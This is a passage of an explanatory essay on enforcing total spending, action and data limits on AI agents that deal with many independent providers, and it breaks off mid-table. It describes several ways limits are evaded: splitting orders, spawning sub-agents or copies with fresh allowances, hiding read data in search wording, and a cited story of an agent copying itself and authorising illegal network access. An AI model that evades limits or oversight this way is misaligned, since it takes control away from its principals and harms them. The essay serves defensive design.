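# Enforcing total spending and action limits on AI agents across independent providers

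## Why no single provider sees an agent's total

An aggregate limit is a cap on the sum of an AI agent's spending, actions or data access across every firm and service it uses. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives three examples: a procurement agent that may spend at most $500, an agent that responds to system failures and may make at most 20 changes to live systems, and a research agent that may make at most 100 paid requests. Each limit applies to a total, but each firm that serves the agent has a record of only the activity that passed through it.

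### The parties to a task

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes the loop in three steps: the model plans how to make progress, the software carries out an action with the available tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next plan. The loop can run for many rounds with nobody watching, so a limit that depends on someone reading the monthly bill comes too late.

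The model provider is the company that runs the model and charges for its use, usually by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. A tool server performs a service or returns data, such as a web search or a delivery quote, when the agent calls it. Merchants sell things, and payment firms move the money. All of these are providers. The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose limit applies.

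*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a deployer as the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users. A deployer can generally see all of an agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only those that concern its own service. If an agent had only one deployer, that deployer would be a natural choice to keep the total. But as Chan and colleagues point out, a user may be able to combine systems from several deployers into a single agent, and then each deployer also sees only part of the agent's output.

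Tool servers see only part of an agent's activity by design. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to tool servers, the application that the user runs is called the host, and it opens a separate connection to each server. The host keeps the full conversation history and gives each server only the context it needs. Under the protocol's design principles, a server cannot read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Every request is also self-contained, so the protocol itself keeps no tally across requests. This is sensible security, since a weather service doesn't need to read a user's email, but it also means that a tool server cannot work out how much the agent has spent elsewhere.

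### A $500 task

Suppose a design studio gives an agent $500 to cover every cost of equipping a meeting room. The agent software runs on the studio's computer. It spends $14 on one company's model for planning and $6 on another company's model for reading product photographs. It also spends $5 on a search service, $9 on a price-history database and $3 on a service that quotes delivery charges. Then it buys a projector for $310 from one merchant and a screen for $180 from another. Both purchases go through the same payment firm, while the model providers and tool servers bill the studio directly.

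The total is $527, which is $27 over the $500 limit. The largest single purchase was $310. Even the payment firm, which handled both purchases, recorded only $490. If it knew about the limit, it would conclude that the studio had $10 left.

| Party | Amount on its record | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model provider | $14 | Text sent to its model, the replies, tokens used | Work sent to the other model; whether a purchase mentioned in the text went through |
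| Second model provider | $6 | The photographs and its model's replies | The planning, the tools, the purchases |
| Search service | $5 | Queries and results | What the agent did with the results |
| Price-history database | $9 | Which products the agent looked up | Whether it bought any of them |
| Delivery-quote service | $3 | Addresses and parcel sizes | Whether an order followed |
| Projector merchant | $310 | Its own order and payment | The screen, the models, the tools |
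| Screen merchant | $180 | Its own order and payment | The projector, the models, the tools |
| Payment firm | $490 | Both merchants, with amounts and dates | Model and tool charges that the studio pays another way |
| The studio's own software | Up to $527 | Every request it sent and every reply it received | Charges that arrive later, the result of a request whose reply got lost, anything the agent does outside the software |

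The first model provider may hold more information than its row shows, because an agent often sends its recent history back to the model as text. But the provider has no way to check whether a purchase mentioned in that text, such as the $310 projector, took place. The studio's software comes closest to having a full record, but the studio controls it, so the record is of limited use to an outsider who has reason to doubt the studio.

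Reid and colleagues call the general condition cross-organisational opacity. Each organisation has its own logs, identity systems and monitoring, which stay separate unless somebody builds a way to combine them.

### What separate caps add up to

Providers already cap their own charges. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer can set a hard monthly limit for an organisation or a single project, and requests fail with an error once tracked spending reaches it. Enforcement is not instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the limit. This is nearly a complete solution for a customer who uses one model provider and nothing else.

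When several providers each cap an agent's spending, the most the principal can owe is the sum of the caps. For example, if eight providers each enforce a $100 monthly cap, the agent can spend $800 a month without exceeding any of them. If the principal intended a total monthly limit of $500, the agent can exceed it by $300. The maximum rises each time the agent opens an account with another provider.

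Agents can now open those accounts themselves. On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting and other internet infrastructure, announced a protocol it had designed with the payments company Stripe. An agent can use it to create a Cloudflare account, start a paid subscription, register a domain and obtain the credentials to publish an application. A person must accept the terms of service and may have to grant permission, but the rest needs no human involvement. The agent finds services in a catalogue, Stripe vouches for the user's identity, and Stripe gives the provider a payment token to bill, so the agent never handles a card number. To address the concern that an agent might buy dozens of domains, Cloudflare points to a default limit of $100 a month on what the agent can spend at any one provider.

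Stripe Projects, the product built on this protocol, enforces every limit separately for each provider, according to Stripe's documentation. Even the "global" limit is only a default cap for each provider. In Stripe's own example, a $100 global limit allows $300 of spending across three providers. The catalogue has more than 60 providers, and an agent that used 60 of them could spend $6,000 a month under the original default, although few real projects would come near that.

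No single provider sees an agent's total partly because of how the payments work. Mestci (2026), in *Stripe*, reports on a talk in which Rami Banna, the product lead for Stripe Projects, said that Stripe creates a separate token for each provider from the same payment method. Each provider then bills against its own token. Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* presents per-provider limits as a way to keep an agent from using up the whole budget at a single provider. The limits do that well enough, but they don't cap the agent's total spending across providers.

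Oddly, Stripe has the total for the charges it handles. In Stripe's sample output, the command for viewing spending lists the charges from each provider with their sum underneath. Stripe shows the customer this sum but applies its limits to each provider's charges separately.

Stripe advises customers who want a combined cap to set individual limits that add up to the budget. This works, but it can block purchases that the budget would cover. If the studio split its $500 evenly among eight providers, each provider's limit would be $62.50, and the agent could not buy the $180 screen even on the first day. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a similar gap in Amazon's Bedrock service. Bedrock enforces its budget controls on its own servers, which makes them stronger than any control in the customer's software, but they cannot enforce a total that includes spending at other providers.

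### Why totals go over

Sometimes the cause is a malfunction. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects, along with 47 related entries such as requests for missing budget controls. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. In a retry loop, the agent keeps repeating a failed step, and each attempt costs a few cents. The most serious case was an unintended bill of about $2,150. Khan specifically looked for failures, so the figures don't show how common they are, and two raters agreed only moderately on which mechanism each entry belonged to. Still, the retry loop is a recognisable fault, and a per-provider cap may not stop it. If the studio's software switches to another model provider whenever a request fails, the loop could continue at the second provider after the first provider's cap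 is reached.

A lost message can cause similar damage without a loop. Zhu and Wang describe a case where a coordinating program is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and returns A's allowance to the pool.
4. B receives that allowance and spends it.
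5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The program has now made three payments on an allowance of two. Each step was reasonable given what the coordinator knew at the time.

Sub-agents acting at the same time can overspend even when every component works correctly. An agent may start copies of itself to divide up a job. If two copies check the budget at the same moment, both find $180 left, and each spends $150, they spend $300 in total. Eleven of Khan's entries involve agents handing work to several sub-agents like this. In Khan's experiment, an unprotected version of the pattern went over its cap in all 30 runs. A version with a locked counter, which lets only one worker at a time check and reduce the balance, never did. Programmers can therefore fix the problem inside a single program, but seven independent firms have no shared counter to lock. Sub-agents can also be hard to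 find. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that there were no good methods for telling when an agent had created one.

A shared budget can cause problems even when agents stay within it. Reid and colleagues imagine a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid service. No agent has a reason to hold back, so together they empty the pool well before it refills. Every task then stalls, even for agents that used very little.

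Deliberate splitting is harder to deal with. If the studio requires a partner's approval for any purchase above $100, an employee could tell the agent to buy $480 of equipment in five orders of $96 from five merchants. Each merchant would receive an ordinary small order. Chan and colleagues raise an equivalent concern about AI systems themselves. Someone could avoid detection by building an agent from several deployers' systems, each of which might look too minor for its deployer to monitor.

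A principal whose agent has malfunctioned, or whose sub-agents have interfered with each other, wants the limit to hold and will share the records willingly. But someone who deliberately splits purchases to evade the limit may control the software that holds the most complete record of them, and so could withhold it. Catching that person requires outside evidence, which could come from identifiers that tie each request to an agent or from rules that require providers to share their records.

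### What enforcement needs

Somebody has to define what a total includes before it can be enforced, because nobody can settle that afterwards from spending records. If the studio's $500 limit covers only goods, its agent spent $490 and complied. If the limit also covers models and tools, the agent overspent by $27.

The second requirement is a known principal, because whoever counts the charges has to know which ones belong together and whose limit they fall under. A provider's billing account may not identify that principal. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose developers all reach a model through one shared credential. The model provider bills all the use to that credential, so the bill cannot show which developer's agents incurred the cost. The provider's figure combines too many people's use to enforce a limit on one person, and it still omits charges from other providers.

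Someone must also keep a running total of what the agent has used, and that total will usually lag a little. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for giving agents formal resource budgets, deals with this problem for model use, where the number of tokens is known only after a call finishes. Its monitor can therefore halt an agent before the next call, but it cannot stop a single large call from exceeding the budget. Card limits have a similar weakness. An issuer that uses Stripe's spending controls can limit a cardholder's total spending across all the cards it has issued to that person, but tips and fees that arrive later can still push the total past the limit.

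Finally, someone must be able to refuse a request before it goes through. OpenAI's spend alerts only notify the customer, while its hard limit stops requests. In the studio's case, the refusal had to come just before the $180 order for the screen, when the other charges already came to $347. The screen merchant could have turned the order down, but it had no record of the agent at all. The studio's software had the total and could have blocked the order, provided that the agent had no other way to place it. Software that an agent's requests must pass through is called a gateway. Zhu and Wang assume a gateway in their proofs, along with authenticated messages and records that survive a crash, and their guarantee does not cover a payment that bypasses the gateway.

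## Choosing what to count: money, actions and data

The design studio might tell its agent, "Equip the meeting room for $500, don't do anything drastic, and be careful with our client files." Only the $500 is a number, and the studio hasn't said whether that limit resets next month or what happens to it if the studio returns the projector. "Drastic" and "careful" also need numbers before software can enforce them, such as a maximum number of orders and a maximum amount of client data the agent may read.

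### Why one score is not enough

If money, actions and data share a single score, an agent can use less of one and more of another. Suppose the studio gives the agent 500 points and deducts one point for each dollar spent, ten for each order and a tenth of a point for each client record read. An agent that buys nothing could then read 5,000 client records, though the studio never intended unspent money to allow more access to data.

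Separate counters rule out this exchange, because the agent has to stay within every limit at once. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent programming framework that tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars separately and stops a run once any limited amount reaches zero. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent must have a limit on everything the parent has a limit on. Otherwise an agent with 20 tool calls left could start a sub-agent with no limit on calls. *Agent Contracts* also sets separate limits on cumulative spending, rounds of the agent's loop, external calls and elapsed time. The credits passed between agents in Zhu and Wang's work have several dimensions for the same reason.

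For the studio, the result might look like this:

| Counter | Unit | Limit for the task | What can reduce the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $0.00001 | $500, including models, tools, tax and delivery | A refund that has arrived |
| Actions | One order placed with a merchant | 5 | Nothing |
| Data | One byte read from client files | 20,000 | Nothing |

Some events go on more than one counter. Buying the $310 projector adds $310 to the spending counter and one to the order counter. Reading a client folder may cost no money, so a spending limit would not count it.

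### Units, refunds and currencies

The unit of money has to be small. Khan counts in whole units of $0.00001, so a cap of 540 units is about half a cent. If a counter rounded each charge to the nearest cent, a loop of 10,000 model calls at $0.004 each would cost $40 but be recorded as zero. Rounding up is safer than rounding to the nearest unit because the error then never lets the agent exceed the limit. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft web standard for measuring advertising, counts privacy loss instead of money, but it also keeps budgets in small units (millionths) and rounds every deduction up.

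A dollar counter also needs price data. The *Concordat* software counts tokens and tool calls automatically, but it has no model prices, so the application has to supply the dollar amounts. If the application fails to do this, the dollar counter doesn't increase while the agent keeps spending. A token limit alongside the dollar limit would still stop the run.

Refunds are risky because the easy way to record one is as a negative charge. Version 0.0.3 of the *Concordat* software accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative allowance. The next version rejects negative amounts. It is better to record a refund as a separate type of entry that refers to a specific earlier charge, cannot exceed that charge, and counts only once.

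It also matters when the software credits a refund. Suppose the agent has spent $490 and returns the $310 projector, but the merchant keeps a restocking fee of $46.50. If the software credits the full $310 when the agent requests the return, the agent can buy another $310 projector, and the studio pays $536.50 in total. If the software waits for the money, it credits $263.50 and correctly blocks the second purchase. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) similarly treats settlement receipts as the only ground truth about how much any reversal recovered.

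Even with careful handling of refunds, an agent could buy and return projectors all week without its net spending passing $500, but the limit of five orders would stop it.

When an agent buys in a foreign currency, the system needs an exchange rate to count the purchase against the budget. Suppose the screen costs €170. At $1.06 to the euro, the order uses $180.20 of the budget. If the rate has moved to $1.09 when the charge settles, and the card adds a 3% foreign transaction fee, the studio pays $190.86. The simplest approach is to set the limit in one currency, reserve somewhat more than the current rate requires, and correct the running total when the final charge arrives. A separate limit for each currency avoids the conversion, but the agent can spend the full limit in every currency.

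### When the limit resets

The studio's $500 covers one task and never resets. A standing limit for an agent that works all year needs some period, and the choice of period changes how much the limit allows.

If a cap of $100 a day resets at midnight, an agent can spend $100 at 11:58 p.m. and another $100 at 12:01 a.m. It will have spent $200 in three minutes without exceeding either day's cap. Any 24-hour period can overlap two calendar days, so a daily cap only guarantees that the agent spends no more than twice the cap in 24 hours.

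When providers reset their limits in different time zones, a daily limit may not hold even for a single calendar day. Suppose a New York company splits its $100 daily limit into $50 at each of two providers. One provider resets at midnight in London, which is 7 p.m. in New York. The other resets at midnight in San Francisco, which is 3 a.m. in New York. Between one New York midnight and the next, the agent can spend $50 at each provider before its reset and $50 after it, for a total of $200. If both providers reset at midnight in New York, the agent could spend at most $100 in that time. The providers' daily reports won't make the problem obvious, because they cover different 24-hour periods.

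With a rolling window, which has no reset, the software adds each proposed charge to everything the agent spent in the previous 24 hours and allows the charge only if the total is at most $100. An agent that spends $100 at 11:58 p.m. can spend nothing more until 11:58 p.m. the next day.

A rolling window takes more bookkeeping than a fixed one, because it needs the time and amount of every recent charge instead of one number and a date. Providers whose clocks disagree may also place the same charge on different sides of the cut-off. People may find a rolling window harder to plan around, because the budget comes back in pieces, at times that depend on when the agent spent it.

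A rolling daily cap of $100 still allows $3,000 over 30 days. Mohammadi therefore suggests using short windows to limit bursts and longer ones to limit sustained campaigns. A company could set limits of $100 in any 24 hours and $500 in any 30 days, but an agent that spent $100 a day for five days would then be unable to spend anything for most of a month.

Refunds also complicate limits that reset each period. If a $310 refund for a May purchase arrives in June, and the software credits it to June, an agent with a $500 monthly limit can make $810 of new purchases that month. That is fine if the principal wants to limit the net cash leaving the account, but not if the principal wants to limit new purchases, so the principal has to specify which one the limit covers.

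### Counting actions

An action limit doesn't require prices or exchange rates, but someone has to decide what counts as one action. If the studio allows an agent five requests to an image service, the agent can still ask for 1,000 images in a single request.

In *AEGIS*, Priya, Taylor and Araujo (2026) study overload of this kind in tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Retrieving 100 videos is far more demanding than retrieving 100 text records, and generating 100 images typically takes far more computing than fetching 100 existing ones. Their system therefore checks each request's parameters and uses a unit suited to the material, such as records for text or seconds for video. Tool makers use different names for the same quantity, such as "limit", "maxResults" and "count", so a language model translates each tool's parameters into a common vocabulary in advance. AEGIS restricts individual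 requests and doesn't keep a running total, but a total across many providers would need the same translation to avoid adding quantities that aren't comparable.

Server load is also a poor guide to harm. A limit of 100 actions counts a file read the same as a bank transfer, so it is either too strict for reads or too loose for transfers.

One response is to weight actions by risk. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives low-risk tools a weight of 0, medium-risk tools 1 and high-risk tools 4, and uses these weights to choose which tools an agent should have for a task. The exact numbers matter little for that purpose, as long as the gap is large enough that the software never chooses one irreversible action over a short chain of reversible ones. In a budget, they would matter a great deal. An agent with a limit of 20 points could make five bank transfers but read an unlimited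 number of files, because reading has a weight of 0. The weights also apply to one tool at a time, so they don't account for dangerous sequences. Reading the payroll and sending an email may each be harmless alone but harmful in that order.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) sets a budget for the cumulative safety cost of a whole workflow. Before each step, the software estimates the tail risk, meaning how bad rare bad outcomes could be. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the software rejects the step, returns to the earlier state and generates a different action. This method can account for sequences of actions, but how well it does so depends on how well the estimate captures them.

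Mohammadi's proposal is more concrete because its weights have a unit. It charges each action for the loss that would remain after every available remedy, such as cancelling the order or recovering the money, using a high percentile of the possible losses rather than the average. A cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract therefore get very different charges. If money, data loss and legal exposure have no common unit, the charge becomes a list of separate amounts, which is again a reason to use separate counters.

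Mohammadi tested this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents at a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and a price alert gave them all a reason to buy at once. The simulated company recovered 75% of an order's value on average. The charge was 52% of the order's value, because the loss would exceed that in only one case in twenty. With individual caps alone, the agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With the shared budget, they never exceeded the tolerance.

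The shared budget also limited losses when an attacker broke a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The individual caps let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000 however small the orders were, because the charge depends on the money at risk and not on the number of orders. But the budget also blocked most of the purchases that the alert set off, even though buying made sense for each agent. It admitted only 14% of them, compared with all routine purchases before the alert.

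The budget guarantees only that the charges add up to no more than the limit, so these results depend on the charges being right. If someone classifies a non-refundable transfer as refundable, or if one event causes many losses that the pricing treated as independent, the company can lose more than it budgeted for. To reduce this risk, Mohammadi has a trusted registry classify each action, so the agent cannot choose its own label, and charges anything unrecognised at the highest matching rate. AEGIS, by contrast, lets requests to unclassified tools through without a check. This would be a serious flaw in an aggregate limit, since an agent could keep its actions from being counted by using a new tool.

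Weighting actions by risk makes the total harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the logs can verify that an agent made 20 changes, but to verify that it used 20 units of risk, they must accept someone's choice of weights. For a small principal like the studio, a few plain counts are probably better: unlimited drafts, five orders and no long-term contracts.

### Counting the data an agent reads

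Unlike a payment, an agent's disclosure of data can't be reversed, so a data limit has to count access before anything leaks. Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) propose a data meter to do this in *L3M*. L3M is a runtime, the software that runs agents and carries out their requests. The meter is a design for an extension and isn't part of the version they built.

In this design, stored data carries a label such as "payroll" or "pii" (personally identifiable information). "Public" is the lowest label and "NonPublic" the highest. Each time an agent takes in data, the runtime adds the number of bytes to that agent's counter for the label. The counter only grows. Refusals come from a separate limit that checks the counter, so a mistake in the limit cannot corrupt the count.

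It might seem more natural to count data as it leaves. The trouble is that labels don't survive the model. An agent that has read the payroll could turn the salaries into a list of page numbers or hide them in the wording of a web search, and nothing in the output would mark it as payroll data. Yet the output cannot contain more information about the payroll than the agent took in. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

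I(secret; output) ≤ I(secret; agent's state) ≤ bytes of the secret that the agent read

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much one thing reveals about another. If the agent has read 64 bytes of payroll data, it can leak at most those 64 bytes, even if it sends out a million bytes.

The design also counts the bytes that an agent sends after it has read data with a given label. This gives a tighter bound:

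leak ≤ min(total bytes read, total bytes sent)

An agent that reads the entire payroll and then sends a single 50-byte message has leaked at most 50 bytes. The bound must be calculated from totals, as the smaller of all bytes read and all bytes sent. If an agent reads 64 bytes and sends two 50-byte messages, the bound is 64 bytes. Adding separate bounds for each message would give 100, which is more than the agent read. Narrow channels are useful because they limit leaks however much an agent has read. If an agent with access to private files can only pick one of 256 options from a menu that the recipient already understands, its choice reveals at most one byte.

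All of this assumes that all data passes through the meter before reaching the agent. Eisenach and colleagues try to ensure this by having the runtime do the counting instead of the individual tools, so a new tool is metered as soon as someone registers it. Outside data that matches no rule counts as NonPublic.

The assumption is plausible when one runtime handles everything, but much less so across independent providers. Suppose the studio's agent calls a tool server to summarise a client folder that the server can open directly. The runtime would count the returned summary but not the data the server read, and it could not detect where else the server sent that data. Message timing can also carry information that a byte counter misses.

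A byte count doesn't show how sensitive the data is. A thousand nine-digit social security numbers take up 9,000 bytes, less than most photographs, and would fit within the studio's limit of 20,000. Separate labels help because the studio could set a much lower limit for identity numbers than for floor plans.

### Adding up privacy loss

Agents often need statistics about people and not the underlying records, such as the average salary in a department. Byte counts say little about these, because one short number can help to reveal whether a particular person is in the data. Differential privacy offers a different unit. The data holder adds random noise to each answer, and a loss parameter called ε (epsilon) limits how much the answer can depend on any one person. For two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers:

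Pr[answer from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer from D′ is in S]

With ε = 1, one person's record can make an answer at most about 2.7 times as likely. An observer who started out 50% sure that the person was in the data could become at most 73% sure.

Suppose that five independent data holders have records about the same person, and each answers an agent's questions with a total loss of 1. If their noise is independent, the probability of a particular set of answers is the product of the five holders' separate probabilities. The five ratios therefore multiply to at most e^5, or about 148, and the combined bound is ε = 5. The same observer's confidence could rise from 50% to more than 99%, although the actual leak may be far smaller because 5 is a worst case. Each holder can correctly report that it kept to 1, but none of them can see the combined bound. If the holders had data on entirely different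 people, the bound for each person would still be 1, and no holder can tell from its own records which case applies.

Web advertising has a similar problem in reverse, with many companies wanting to query data held on one person's device. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the count on the device. The browser records which adverts a person saw, groups them into periods such as weeks, and keeps a separate privacy budget for each advertiser in each period. When the person buys something, the advertiser requests an encrypted report, and the browser deducts the privacy loss from the relevant budget before releasing the report. A separate service combines reports from many people and gives the advertiser only totals.

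The deduction depends on what the person contributed. In the paper's example, someone buys shoes for $70 and the advertiser's query allows for purchases of up to $100, so the browser deducts 70% of the requested ε. It deducts nothing for a period in which the person saw no relevant advert. Once the budget for a period has run out, the browser replaces that period's data with blanks. It hides this from the advertiser because the state of the budget would itself reveal something about the person. A system enforcing a spending limit can return an ordinary error message, but one enforcing this kind of privacy limit has to withhold data silently, which may bias the advertiser's statistics.

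Each budget covers the adverts a person saw in a given period, regardless of when the advertiser asks about them. A new week's budget applies only to new data, so advertisers can't gain further access to old data by waiting. W3C, whose draft builds on this work, sets the period at seven days, starting at a random hour for each browser, and calls the choice of a week "largely arbitrary".

Even when each advertiser has a separate budget, privacy losses add up if advertisers pool their results. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that one advertiser can learn more than its budget allows even if nobody colludes. What one advertiser learns affects which adverts people see next, and that changes the data that other advertisers query. In the worst case, the excess grows in proportion to the number of advertisers. The paper's remedy is a global budget on each device that covers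 every advertiser.

However, an attacker can use up a shared budget. With a global budget of 8 and a budget of 1 for each advertiser, the values used in the tests, an attacker with eight domain names could use up a person's whole global budget in one visit by redirecting the browser through all of them. Big Bird therefore adds quotas for sites that show adverts and sites that sell things, and limits how many new sites can start drawing on the budget after a single user action, such as a click.

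On real advertising data, the median error in honest advertisers' results was 5.2% without an attack. A simulated attack raised it to 48.5% with a plain global budget, but only to 5.5% with the quotas. An attacker with perfect knowledge of every device's remaining quotas could still push the error to 28.6%. Tholoniat and colleagues rejected the idea of limiting the number of requests instead. Most adverts never lead to a purchase and use none of the privacy budget, so a request limit would either block harmless activity or be loose enough for attackers to stay under.

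W3C has adopted the Big Bird method, whose inventors consider its global budget the sound guarantee. W3C treats that budget as a backstop, because a budget large enough for many advertisers is too large to protect anyone much by itself. The arithmetic supports this concern, because at ε = 8 the protected data can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to nearly 3,000. But the smaller budgets that W3C prefers as the main protection depend on assumptions that W3C itself says cannot hold in practice.

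Both systems work because every query about a person's adverts goes through that person's browser, though someone with two browsers has two budgets. When an agent queries five separate data holders, the people in the data have no single point that every query must pass through. Either the holders have to tell each other what they have answered, or the agent's own software has to keep the total, which means those people must trust the party asking the questions.

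## Deciding whose total is being limited

Suppose the five data holders agree to tell each other what they have answered. They can add up their figures only if they know which questions came from the same principal. If one holder identifies the principal by an email address, another by a card number and a third by the key that signed the request, they may fail to match their records even if they share all of them.

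The aggregation key is whatever the providers match on. Each provider must be able to verify it, and the principal must not be able to get another one easily, because a new key usually brings a new limit.

### What providers could match on

| Aggregation key | Who can verify it | How to get a new one |
|---|---|---|
| User account | The provider that opened it, and sites that accept its login | Sign up with another email address |
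| Legal person | A bank, registry or other body that has checked documents | Form another company, or borrow someone's name |
| Agent instance | The deployer that runs it | Start a new session |
| Payment card | The card's issuer | Apply to another bank, or ask for a virtual card number |
| Wallet (an account on a blockchain) | Anyone, by checking a signature | Create one for free, then move money into it |
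| Cryptographic signing key | Anyone with the matching public key | Generate one in a fraction of a second |

The identifiers that anyone can verify are also the easiest to replace. A wallet is slightly better than a signing key, because someone has to fund it and the transfer leaves a record. New legal persons are much harder to create, but a search service can't check a passport every time an agent sends a query.

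An account or card only partly identifies whose total is being limited. Accounts distinguish users only within one provider, and one person can open several. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. A card's issuer can add up everything bought with that card, but merchants often can't match their records because they may hold different tokens for it, as Stripe's providers do. The card networks have started to mark purchases made by agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues describe, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise these purchases, but the mark doesn't identify whose limit applies.

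A combination works better than any of these alone. Chan, Wei and colleagues call it identity binding. Someone authenticates a legal person and then links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. The provider checks a signature, which is easy, and relies on another body to have checked who the person is.

Ordinary identity binding proves that a key belongs to the studio, but not that the studio has no other keys. To enforce a total limit, the body that vouches for the studio must also link all of its keys to a single reference.

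### What an agent identifier has to carry

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID contains a unique string and a set of attributes, which in the basic version are a description of the system, a database of its past incidents, and links to the instances that created this one and any it created. The deployer sends the ID along with each request the agent makes to a service.

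The proposal is meant for jobs such as shutting down a malfunctioning agent or tracing a scam call to the user behind it. An instance is too small a unit for a spending total, because a per-instance limit would reset whenever a user regenerated a reply, which creates a new instance with a new ID.

If each agent instance is linked to the one it came from, a provider can count all their spending and actions toward the earliest ancestor's total. But a user can avoid the link by copying the old conversation into a new session by hand. A deployer could try to catch this by looking for similar inputs across a user's sessions, though Chan and colleagues consider that invasive enough to reserve for high-stakes uses. Even perfect links wouldn't connect two agents that the same user started separately, since the basic ID doesn't identify the user.

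For providers to combine totals, an identifier would need to carry at least:

- a reference to the principal that is the same at every provider, or that a trusted party can translate into the same one
- a reference to the particular limit, since the studio may have one budget for the meeting room and another for travel
- a link to the agent that started the task, so that sub-agents count towards the same total
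- a signature that covers the request as well as the identifier

Without the last item, an agent could attach a stranger's genuine ID to its own purchases. This would raise the stranger's total and might leave the stranger's own agent unable to buy anything. But a signature can't stop people from lending their identities. A principal who has reached a limit can ask a friend's agent to place the order. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor.

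The access tokens that agents already use don't meet these requirements. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that a token issued under OAuth, a common standard for granting software access to an account, works at only one service. The token can't link an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

### Copies and swarms

Putting a limit on the agent itself is hard, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story to show why. A user asks an agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and brings in a cluster of small open-source agents. One of them authorises illegal access to a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many there were.

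The article gives six reasons why such a group has no natural boundary. Copies may act as one agent or as many. Models from different companies can work together as a unit. An agent's model, instructions and memory can be replaced piece by piece until nothing of the original is left. Some instances last only as long as a small task. A copy may include the whole conversation or only the model, so there may be no clear original. And nobody can yet read a model's internals well enough to tell whether two instances share a goal.

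Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks that these facts make difficult. "Thin" identification ties each action to a human principal, while "thick" identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the AIs themselves. An aggregate limit needs only thin identification, because the studio's $500 limit applies to its total spending, whether one agent spent the money or eighteen did.

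This also avoids a problem that *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, treats as unsolved. Some systems can use biometrics or social connections to establish that an account belongs to a unique human. These methods don't work for agents, because agents are easy to copy and no current standard guarantees that two of them are distinct. That is a serious problem if agents are to vote, but a spending limit only requires the principal to be unique.

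### Tying agents to a company

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Every action would carry a credential signed with the A-corp's key. A merchant could check it in milliseconds against a public registry, which would also record the human owners. No A-corps exist yet, and Arbel and colleagues argue that the law would eventually have to require them, because some buyers and sellers prefer not to be identified.

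An A-corp is useful as an aggregation key because it outlasts the instances that act for it, and whatever any of them does with its credentials counts as the company's action. It also provides a crude spending limit without shared records. If the studio puts $500 into an A-corp and nobody gives the company credit, it can't pay out more than $500, however many providers it deals with. This doesn't limit orders or data access, and model providers that bill at the end of the month are giving credit, so the company could owe them more than $500.

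The credentials don't record total spending across instances. In the article's example, the managing agent gives one instance a token that authorises purchases of up to $100. If all seventeen copies held such a token, they could authorise $1,700 between them, and each merchant would still find a valid signature and an amount within the limit.

An owner could also form more companies. Arbel and colleagues reply, in a footnote, that registration and funding costs would discourage owners from forming an A-corp for every instance, and that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. This is a good answer to the worry about millions of companies, but evading a limit may take only five. Suppose it costs $300 to form an A-corp and each one may spend $10,000 a month. Four extra companies would cost $1,200 and raise the owner's limit to $50,000 a month. Arbel and colleagues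 say they will address criminals who evade the law by switching identities, but they don't do so in their section on objections.

Totaling by owner is the better approach, and the registry would make it possible. In US futures markets, the regulator already collects identifying information on large traders so it can combine their data across accounts and brokers, as Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents*. Somebody would still have to decide when two companies with overlapping owners count as one. Under futures law, this depends on tests of ownership and control.

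If nobody can identify who owns each agent, an owner can get around a per-identity limit by creating more identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives each new identity very little voting weight. It acknowledges that an operator with thousands of identities could still outvote established members, and recommends charging operators to register. Another option is to give a newcomer no allowance until somebody vouches for it. *AgentValve* (2026), a payment scheme for open markets, assumes that an attacker can create unlimited identities but can deal with honest agents only up to the capacity those agents extend to it.

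### Four sub-agents with fresh allowances

Suppose the studio's agent has spent $100 of its $500 and creates four sub-agents to buy the projector, screen, speakers and furniture. The most they can all spend depends on how the software sets their limits:

| Rule | Each sub-agent's limit | Parent's remaining budget | Maximum total, including the $100 already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sub-agent gets the original limit | $500 | $400 | $2,500 |
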